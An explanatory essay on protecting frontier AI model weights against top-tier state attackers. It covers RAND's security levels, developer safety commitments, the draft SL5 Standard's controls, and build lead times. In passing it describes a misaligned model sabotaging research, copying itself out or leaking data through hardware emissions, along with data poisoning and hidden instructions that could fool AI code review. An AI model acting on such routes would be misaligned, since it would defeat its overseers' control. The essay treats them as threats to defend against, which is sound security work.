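# Lead times for high-assurance AI security and the case for early written commitments

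## Security levels, safety frameworks and the argument in outline

AI security is the protection of AI systems against theft, tampering and sabotage. Most of it looks like security at any large technology company, with strong passwords, prompt software updates and guards at the data centre. The strongest protection might hold against the best-resourced government hacking and spying operations, which can work on one target for years. It requires specially built facilities, chips with security features that current ones lack, and staff who have passed intensive vetting. Its lead time, the time from deciding to build a protection to having it working, is long.

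Some people conclude that AI developers should commit in writing to high-assurance security work long before they need it, because otherwise they will start too late. The argument combines a scale of security levels that the research organisation RAND published in 2024 with the safety policies that AI developers have been publishing since 2023.

### Model weights and why a state would steal them

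A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers. During training, software adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and they encode nearly all of the model's abilities. They are stored as ordinary files, so anyone who copies them can run the model.

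A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. RAND thought the architecture was easier to steal than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

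Theft also removes safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor what users ask and cut off their access, but it cannot do either to someone with a private copy. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights might still be able to undo that training, as Holden Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer cannot recall a leaked model either. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

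Governments have further reasons to want the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest grade of protection, mainly addresses the case of a company close to fully automating AI research. A model that can do this research could speed up the development of its successors, so rival states would have strong reasons to steal it or to keep others from having it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo also worries that a foreign power might sabotage an AI system by planting a hidden backdoor and leaving it unused until a war.

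### Five attackers, five levels

Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying which attackers it is secure against. RAND's researchers warned that without a common standard, organisations can reach very different ideas of adequate protection. They therefore sorted attacking operations into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and compiled 38 ways of gaining access to model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to estimate which grades of attacker could use each method. Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, and a defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks.

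| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
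| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less skill and more access | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
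| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The grades apply to operations, not to countries. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, each with up to ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation.

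RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations in its class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", expected that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies, and warned that some of the work might take years.

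The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also left open which models should have which security level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale from weights to the research ideas behind a model. It keeps the five grades of attacker and leaves the same question open.

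### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on the protections it will apply as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. By September 2024, sixteen companies had announced that they would write one.

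The early frameworks relied on if-then commitments, which are promises to have a given protection in place if a model reaches a given capability. In Karnofsky's version for the Carnegie Endowment, the developer also promises to delay deployment or development if the protection is not ready. His worked example is a model whose advice could give a malicious amateur a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must offer the model only in ways that keep a determined user from extracting such advice, and must store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

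Part of the appeal is that people can sign the same commitment even if they disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will. Those who expect it soon get protections soon, while those who don't expect it agree to little beyond some testing.

Anthropic, for example, activated its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the security half of the standard covers threats from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking, but not from state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with novel attack chains (new combinations of techniques).

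### The argument

Three more terms are useful here. Notice is the time between a developer's learning that it will need a protection and its actually needing it. Preparation is the slow work that makes a security level reachable, and activation is the later, faster step of switching to it. The argument then runs:

1. AI models are coming whose theft by a top-tier state attacker would do enough harm to justify SL5.
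2. SL5 takes years to build.
3. The notice developers will get is shorter than that.
4. Companies will not start early unless they have committed in writing.

Therefore developers must make written commitments to SL5 years before they need it.

The first three premises are about timing. If preparation takes *L* years and a developer gets *N* years' notice, the developer has to start *L* − *N* years before the notice arrives. For example, if the lead time were four years and the notice one year, work would have to begin three years before the company knew it needed the result, and someone would have to pay for a building based on a forecast. A developer can also get no notice at all, if a model's importance becomes clear only after training. Nevo wants prototype facilities that could also shelter such models in an emergency.

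Premises 1 to 3 support starting early by any route, including a law, a government programme or a chief executive's order, and none of them involves a promise. The case for committing early also needs premise 4, which has a weak form and a strong form.

The weak form of the claim is that a company that has made a commitment starts sooner, or puts more people on the work, than it otherwise would. The strong form is that a company without a commitment will start too late, whatever other pressures it faces. The weak form gives a reason to make commitments, to be weighed against their drawbacks and against other ways of getting the same work done. Only the strong form supports the "must" in the conclusion. A company that prepared in time with nothing in writing would refute the strong form but not the weak one.

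An ordinary if-then commitment requires the protection to be in place when the capability arrives, but it sets no start date, so the company has to work backwards to find one. A commitment to prepare would look more like a multi-year roadmap, a written plan with a target security level and dated steps that reach more than 24 months ahead.

People disagree about how firm the commitment has to be. In the discussion under Karnofsky's 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objected that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky wrote in the same discussion that he would have expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and would never have agreed that only the details could change.

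### Who holds versions of it

Premises 1 to 3 clearly appear in the work of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its paper *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* forecasts that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not exist before AI research is automated. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the group's draft standard, add that companies cannot retrofit the slow parts at short notice to buildings, chips or networks designed without them. They want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, with activation taking no more than six months from the decision. The group offers a standard, prototypes and a roadmap that would keep the option open, but its case does not depend on company promises.

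RAND's researchers accept premise 2 and are more guarded about the rest. In 2024 they advised organisations that need to move up several levels within a few years to identify the slow measures and begin them alongside the easier ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise say that the top level has the longest lead times, and that organisations which might one day want it should begin planning as early as possible. They leave each organisation to judge whether it will want that level.

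The strong form of premise 4 is hard to find in print. Nevo comes closest to its negative half. He thinks the country is years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states, and that market forces won't close the gap. A company bears only a fraction of the harm when its systems are compromised, and it will fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. But he proposes a government-led sprint, in which companies' written commitments play no central part.

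The weak form of the argument has more support. In the Carnegie primer, Karnofsky argued that a commitment lets a company build a roadmap. If the company expects the dangerous capability in a certain number of years, it knows when it must have its teams staffed and its storage secured. He quoted Anthropic's report that its security team, among others, had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. Three months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that could deserve "advance preparation and pre-commitments".

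Anthropic had the same hope for its own policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the original framework as an "internal forcing function", something that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone, and credits it with stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the framework tied capability levels to required protections and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026 the company moved much of this to public goals, which it grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. It expects these goals to exert the same kind of pressure. Karnofsky advocated the change and, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

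## What protection against top-tier state attackers consists of

A company that commits to SL5, or only sets it as a goal, takes on specific requirements for its buildings, chips and working habits. The most detailed public list of these requirements is version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026. The draft builds on SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, and adds requirements only where the work has to start years ahead. Later versions will add the many ordinary controls that a high-security network also needs, so a company that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still not be at SL5.

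Official guidance has not gone as far. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, analyses threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models, and found that the standards were not written for such data centres.

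### The attacker

The adversary is what RAND calls an OC5 operation, with 1,000 experts, $1 billion and access that its state has built up over decades. It can try hacking, bribery, burglary and tampering with deliveries together, and it can take its time. Much of the SL5 design therefore assumes that something has already failed, for instance that the attacker controls a server or has recruited an employee.

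An attacker might want more than the weights, so Thiergart and colleagues also cover the research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data going into the company's models and the text coming out. An attacker can use the inputs to plant a backdoor, and a rival who collects enough outputs can train an imitation, a technique known as distillation. The company itself decides which models need this protection ("covered models").

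A covered model could also be the attacker if it tried to sabotage research or copy itself out. The draft treats this as a kind of insider threat. Most of the defences against spies would also help against this, but version 0.1 contains nothing specific to a misaligned model.

### The network and the weight enclaves

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This blocks the usual routes for remote attacks, such as an unpatched web server. Developers train, study and use their models on this network. It can cover several sites, including a city office, as long as every site meets the same building rules and the lines between them carry only encrypted traffic. Each line needs two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

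Nothing on this network is open to the public, so a company could not use it to sell access to a covered model over the internet, which is how AI companies earn much of their money. Thiergart and colleagues expect a company close to automating AI research to get more value from using its best models internally than from serving them to customers, which makes the restriction easier for such a company to accept.

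Within the network, the weights sit in smaller zones called weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single facility and holds only the systems that need direct access to the weights: those that train the model, run it, fine-tune it (train it further) or let researchers examine its internals. Only approved software can run there, and staff must first test each program and sign it cryptographically so that a machine can check that nobody has altered it since.

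The rules are looser outside the enclave. There, code that a covered model writes for a research experiment can run in a confined environment with few privileges before any human has fully reviewed it. This split is meant to put the strictest rules around the weights and give most research more freedom.

### What a bandwidth limit buys

A limit on how fast data can leave the enclave is meant to hold even if every other protection fails. Hardware enforces the limit, so an attacker who controls the computers inside still cannot send data out any faster through that connection. This defense relies on the weights being large, and those of frontier models had already reached terabytes by the time of RAND's 2024 report.

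The time needed to transfer a file is its size in bits divided by the rate in bits per second. The draft gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits, which take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, to transfer at a limit of 10 megabits per second. The table adds some smaller things a spy might want and a much slower channel of one kilobit per second, which a faint electromagnetic leak might provide.

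| What leaves | Size | Through a 10 megabit-per-second limit | Through a 1 kilobit-per-second leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | About 507 years |
| The same weights, rounded to a quarter of the size | 0.5 terabytes | 4.6 days | About 127 years |
| Research notes or code | 1 megabyte | 0.8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | Far less than a millisecond | A quarter of a second |

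An 18.5-day transfer gives a security team more than two weeks to notice that the line is full. But an OC5 operation can last years, so the delay gives little protection if nobody is watching. A thief who accepts a somewhat worse model can also finish sooner by rounding the weights to fewer digits. However, a thief who uses only one per cent of the traffic to avoid notice needs about five years to copy the full file. Thiergart and colleagues want monitoring as well, with the limit as a hard ceiling in case the monitoring fails.

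For even an unnoticed theft at full speed to take two years, the limit in this example would have to be about 250 kilobits per second, which starts to restrict legitimate work. If an AI agent writes 50 tokens a second and a token takes about four bytes, 10 megabits per second is enough for the output of about 6,000 agents, while 250 kilobits per second is enough for about 150. A company automating its research might well want more agents than that.

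To get around this, the draft suggests that the company could move data-heavy systems into the enclave, remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or send out only a high-level experiment plan for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out. All of these options rely on the outputs staying much smaller than the model, and the draft calls for different controls if they don't.

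The limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out, and the draft requires encrypted drives for any large transfer between enclaves. It also does not prevent sabotage, which requires sending data in, or stop an intruder from using the model where it is. Distillation remains possible too, because it uses the model's answers, which the connection is meant to carry.

Research ideas are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, and that someone might pass one on in, for example, a 30-minute call. The ideas are also worth stealing. The researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

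Model weights, though, are so large that defenders can tolerate some leakage. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar argument about a different problem, checking a data centre whose owner may be hiding something. Tolerating leaks of a few kilobits per second makes the defences far cheaper, and such leaks are useless for the usual way of linking distant machines in one training run. Encryption keys are the exception, because a key can leak in a quarter of a second at one kilobit per second. A thief could then use it to unlock a copy of the weights obtained in some other way.

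### Rooms and shielding

A spy can sometimes work out what electronic equipment is processing by measuring its faint radio emissions or its power draw, which is called a side-channel attack. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, whose researchers consulted 21 security experts, judges that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and that outsiders can hardly check because the designs are proprietary.

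The SL5 draft takes its physical security requirements from ICD 705, the US directive on rooms where people handle secret intelligence. Every system with network access to the protected models has to sit in such a room, which the draft calls a Red Zone. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with soundproofing and radio shielding. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. Power conditioning prevents information from leaking through the electricity supply. People enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned.

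The racks that hold the machines inside the enclaves also need shielding. The specification is a 100-decibel reduction over a wide range of frequencies, which leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. One reason for this second layer is that an advanced model might learn to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions.

How much of this protection a company needs depends on which threats it faces. Thiergart and colleagues apply only a subset of ICD 705, and they choose a different subset for a company worried only about theft of weights and keys than for one also worried about sabotage or stolen ideas.

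Experts disagree about whether shielding and soundproofing are worth the expense. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' research on protecting ideas, some people from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether these measures were necessary or justified their cost, while people with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential. Those with intelligence backgrounds presumably know more about what state spies do, but much of their evidence is secret, so a company has to rely partly on trust when deciding whether to take on a large building cost. The Foundation for American Innovation found that current data-centre standards rarely recommend adequate controls on emissions outside classified settings.

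### Chips that keep the weights from their own host

An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs large models, relies on an ordinary computer called the host to start its programs and feed it data. An attacker who takes over the host is therefore in a good position to read the model's weights, even if the data center is physically secure.

The draft proposes making the accelerator a separate security domain. Weights arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator can decrypt them. It blocks the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the data and computes with it, then re-encrypts anything sensitive before restoring access. The accelerator keeps its keys in a store that the host can't open, runs only signed code, and encrypts what it sends to neighbouring chips.

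Before an accelerator receives weights, it uses a key its manufacturer built in to prove what it is and what software it started with, a step called attestation. Tamper protection covers the parts where data must be unencrypted during computation, and may erase secrets if someone interferes with the chip.

Controlling what code can run and making intercepted data unreadable matter more in AI training than elsewhere, because security teams may be unable to monitor the traffic. They usually inspect traffic at the edge of a network or at checkpoints within it. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that these inspection points don't exist there.

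Part of this technology is already sold as confidential computing, which relies on hardware that isolates memory and on attestation of the running program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how to run a model this way to protect both the user's data and the developer's weights.

Commercial chips still fall short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the host's processor, but under the draft, the accelerator should control both. Vendors also generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to resist. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's newer Rubin generation extends encryption to a whole rack of chips, which should help protect intercepted traffic but does not by itself solve the other two problems.

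Another weakness of signed code is that a hijacked host might run individually approved, harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible answers, though they do not yet know whether either is practical for training or for research on a model's internals. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the accelerator's built-in software checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, engineers can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of those leaks anything. The second approach needs no help from the chip maker but is more work for the company.

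### Vetted staff and two-person rules

A state can bribe or threaten the people who run the machines, or plant its own, so the draft sorts every job into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

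Employees' duties also increase with the level. From SenL-3 upwards, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 some restrictions continue after they leave the company.

Two-person rules limit what any one employee can do. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from a SenL-5 custodian. A single corrupt employee therefore cannot defeat these controls, although two working together might.

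The vetting itself is the weaker part. A private company can check the form only against sources it can legally access, and a foreign intelligence service can give its recruit a clean history. Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they do not know whether it is good enough. If it isn't, even a company that has firmly promised to reach SL5 will need the government's help to do so.

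### Components and incoming data

An attacker who can't break into the finished building may be able to tamper with its parts before it opens. According to IAPS, the parts at risk include cables, cooling and power systems, and computer hardware. A chip altered in the factory is the worst case, because a backdoor in the chip can bypass every other protection.

The draft asks companies to keep an inventory of their suppliers, assess them continuously, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. It also asks companies to inspect critical parts before use, for example with X-rays, and to test a sample of accelerators to check that their security features work as specified. Where possible, companies should buy from more than one supplier. This will often be impossible for AI chips, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that having so few vendors also leaves buyers little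 leverage over them.

An AI developer also has to bring in data from outside, because training requires enormous amounts of text, code and images, much of it from sources the developer doesn't control. Any of it might contain material intended to plant a backdoor, or instructions that mislead a model as it reads. If the developer uses AI to review its own code, one hidden instruction could get malicious software approved.

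All outside data therefore goes first to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it, and people review all or a sample of what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available methods do not stop sophisticated attackers and that the problem needs research breakthroughs. They still require the screening, along with investment in better methods. This is the weakest part of the design, since neither money nor an early start guarantees a breakthrough.

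### What isolation costs researchers

Much AI research consists of small, quick experiments. A researcher opens an interactive session with access to the model, types a few lines of code, looks at the result and changes something. The draft bans such sessions inside weight enclaves. Every script, even an exploratory one, must be tested and signed before it can access the weights. This mostly burdens people who fine-tune models or study their internals, since they can't do that work without the weights.

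Training across several sites may become impossible, because the machines regularly exchange updates that can be about as large as the model itself. In the earlier example, one exchange of two terabytes would take 18.5 days, since the limit meant to slow a thief slows the developer equally. Separate enclaves may also have no direct network connection, so couriers would have to carry the updates on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might work with one exchange a day, but call the idea speculative. If no such method works, the company has to fit the whole run into one facility.

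Staff with access to the network have to work in a windowless room, with no phone and no video calls. Protecting research ideas at the same level would be harder on them. The top-level measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list include travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on moving between the most sensitive projects. The ban is a particular problem in AI, where good work often combines ideas from several areas. The measures also allow no exceptions during an emergency, even if systems are down.

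Their experts broadly agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the expense. That is hard to settle without knowing how much the security would slow research. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a notice from the research training programme MATS, lists measuring researchers' productivity behind an air gap among the Task Force's current projects. The Task Force is also building a prototype data centre with AI developers, and Anthropic has planned trials of isolated research environments.

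A company might accept SL5 as a precaution if it slowed research by a few per cent, but no company with close rivals would switch before it had to if research ran at half speed. It could still build the facilities early and leave the strictest rules off until then, so it is useful to treat preparation and activation as separate steps.

### What the draft leaves open

Apart from private vetting and data screening, the biggest doubt is about the connections between sites. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether any long-distance connection can withstand a top-tier state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series. They raise this question about distributed training, but it seems to apply equally to the connection between a remote office and the data centre. If that connection cannot be secured, researchers may have to move to the data centre.

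Several other open questions affect what a company would order from a builder or a chip maker. These include whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, what the bandwidth limits should be, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely an employer can monitor staff, and the draft has no settled way of screening people who are not US citizens to an equal standard. It also lets a company's own security chief certify the building, whereas a government facility would need official accreditation, and leaves open whether this gives any real assurance. I think this is one of the more serious gaps, because outsiders would have only the company's word that it had reached SL5.

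### RAND's narrower design

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) makes a more limited proposal, for purpose-built SL5 facilities used only for inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions. The design divides the system into strictly separate partitions. Data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction, control the flow. The report also proposes formal verification for the messages that cross between partitions, a mathematical proof that the rules do what their designers intended.

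Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March. They started from the losses an operator must avoid, then cut every step and feature that the task doesn't need. The result was a custom-built site with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people. It works intermittently, and its users have to tolerate delays. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited upside. This challenges the SL5 Standard, which adds controls to a working research environment, though a research environment can't drop nearly as many features.

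Running a finished model is easier to isolate than developing one, mainly because the software can stay the same for months. That gives engineers time to examine it thoroughly or prove properties of it. During development, programmers change the code constantly, and each change would need a new check.

Data flows are also simpler at an inference site than at a training site. Weights go in once and never need to come out, and the questions and answers are small. Training takes in vast amounts of outside data and keeps producing checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model that let a run resume after a fault. Each checkpoint is also a copy of the model that a thief could carry away, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out. An inference site needs a few operators, while a development site needs researchers who understand the model and want to examine its internals.

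RAND says that such sites can be built today with proven technologies. Its researchers had ruled out SL5 for the time being in 2024, when they assumed that a model had to be constantly available online, as commercial customers expect. The new design drops that requirement. Its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make it unsuitable for most purposes, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design has also not yet been engineered in detail or prototyped.

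A secure inference site also doesn't protect a model before it arrives there. A spy who has copied the weights from the training cluster would only need to attack the better-defended inference site to tamper with the model or read users' queries. A company automating its research could still use RAND's design for part of the system, by running a covered model in such a site to write experiment plans that weaker models elsewhere carry out. But the company would also have to train the model's successor, which requires the flexibility that RAND's design removes.

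## Lead times: which parts take years and which take weeks

The argument's second premise is that SL5 takes years to build. Nobody has built an SL5 research network, so we can't measure directly how long one takes. But some of its parts resemble things people have built, and for those we can ask how long the work takes and what has to happen first.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* measures an AI model's lead time from planning to deployment. These lead times are growing because developers that once rented a few computers now need new data centres and more chip factories.

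A project's lead time is usually shorter than the sum of its parts, since different teams can work at once. It equals the length of the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each task has to wait for the one before it. If task *j* takes *d*ⱼ months and can start only when all its prerequisites are done, then it finishes at

*F*ⱼ = *d*ⱼ + (the latest finishing time among its prerequisites),

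and the project's lead time is the largest *F*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secure site needs a building (24 months), vetted staff (12 months) and a new kind of chip (36 months), plus six months of installation and testing once all three are ready. If work on all three starts together, the lead time is 36 + 6 = 42 months. Halving the construction time would save nothing, because the chip would still arrive in month 36. Cutting the chip's time to 20 months would save only 12 months, because the building would still take 24.

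Premise 2 therefore holds if SL5 requires even one slow chain that nobody can shorten. To refute it, a critic has to show that each slow chain either can be shortened or isn't needed for SL5.

### Sites and buildings

The best data are on ordinary data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimated the time from project approval to running chips in ten countries, including about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians from both completed and announced projects, so some of the dates are plans. They also leave out the early work on land and permits, so the time from a company's decision is longer.

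Epoch AI measures construction times more directly, using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *AI data centers* puts the largest sites at under two years from empty land to operation. Across all the sites in Epoch's database, the time ranges from just over one year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). OpenAI had power at the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months. The company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a smaller data centre there.

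Getting electricity to a data centre often takes longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most American markets, but an average wait of four years for power. The Carnegie figure is lower partly because it includes projects that generate their own power on site. On-site power has queues too, and IFP's *Special Compute Zones* notes that the largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

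None of these figures includes the time needed for the radio shielding, soundproofing and controlled entrances of an SL5 site, and Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate it. In his proposal for the think tank IFP, Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states, so there is no comparable building to use as a guide. Two years is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate for a large secure site in the US built at the usual pace.

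In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $178 million over its life, and a one-year delay costs about $550 million. If shielding delayed opening by three months, the delay alone could cost more than many security measures. A company therefore has good reason to leave shielding out of its ordinary data centres and, if it uses shielding at all, to put it in a separate building.

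Location is the one choice that later building work cannot change. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to consider outer fences and controlled surroundings when they pick a site. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert. A company that chooses a remote site for its cheap power, planning to connect it to a city office, will have put a good building in the wrong place if it cannot secure that connection.

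### New construction or retrofit

America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If these companies can secure their buildings later, there is much less reason to start on SL5 now.

Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, told Perrigo in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" that nobody can retrofit to the necessary level of security. He and his co-author had spent a year on research, including a visit to a large company's data centre with former special forces personnel, but they had not tried a retrofit. IAPS claims, more mildly, that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only way. Thiergart and colleagues rule out retrofits on short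 notice, but not slower ones. Nevo treats the question as open and proposes a study of which existing government and commercial buildings could be converted.

Lead times for upgrading a working data centre probably differ from part to part. An owner can add guards, entrance lobbies and a second encryption device. An owner can also, in principle, install shielded racks when replacing servers, if the hall has the space and cooling. A continuous radio barrier around a whole hall is much harder to add, because it has to close around every pipe, duct and cable that passes through the walls, and customers may be using the machines inside during the work. Thiergart and colleagues want the shielding designed into the building as far as practicable.

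This suggests a cheaper early step, designing one hall in a new data centre so that the owner could shield it later. The company would need to keep the number of openings small and reserve some space, without paying for the shielding yet. It is hard to say whether this would save much until someone prices it. It also would not help with a general-purpose network that is too complicated to defend, the problem Comer and Young had in mind when they favoured custom designs.

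### Chips

The accelerator features that SL5 needs, such as memory that the host computer cannot read, have to be in a chip's design before tapeout, when the designer sends the final design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop, though they do not say how many, and that buyers have to approach vendors while the architecture can still change.

Nvidia described confidential computing on its H100 chip in August 2023. Its August 2025 white paper covers the next generation, Blackwell, which still relied on the host's processor to isolate memory. This is weak evidence about how long it takes to remove that reliance, since Nvidia may have had little reason to try. It does show that waiting for the next generation is not enough if no large customer insists on the change.

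The security experts whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 report agreed overwhelmingly on two points. One was that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting model weights and was feasible in the near term.

A manufacturer can change some of a finished chip's behaviour through firmware, the chip's built-in software, but nobody can add a missing circuit. However, Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a replacement cycle of three to six years for chips and servers, and they model a data centre over twelve years. A company could therefore construct a suitable building first and install better chips later. The building would not reach SL5 until those chips arrived, but construction would no longer be holding it up.

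### People

A standard US government background check can take "months, even years", according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Investigators go through criminal and financial records and may interview friends and relatives. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and the checks might never succeed for a large fraction of the people a secret project would want.

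Thiergart considers government vetting too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many people who are not US citizens, so the draft standard includes a private vetting scheme. Private vetting should be faster because a company controls its own queue, but Thiergart and colleagues do not say how long it takes. New staff can get provisional access during vetting if the company adds other safeguards, which saves time but somewhat reduces security.

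Lead times depend heavily on how many people need the strictest vetting. Nevo told AI Frontiers that the SL5 rules would affect only small groups working directly on frontier models. Some of RAND's interviewees insisted that the number of people with authorised access to the weights had to fall to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

Under the two-person rule, a secure area staffed around the clock needs 2 × 168 = 336 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that takes at least nine full-time staff per area, before allowing for holidays and illness. A single small site might therefore manage with a few dozen vetted people, including its engineers. A network with several data centres and an office would need far more.

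Hiring also takes time, and Anthropic's security team is one example. In 2022 it consisted of Jeffrey Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. By February 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double soon, as Ladish (2024) recounted in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. That growth took about two years, and these were ordinary security jobs without SL5 vetting. An established company should be quicker.

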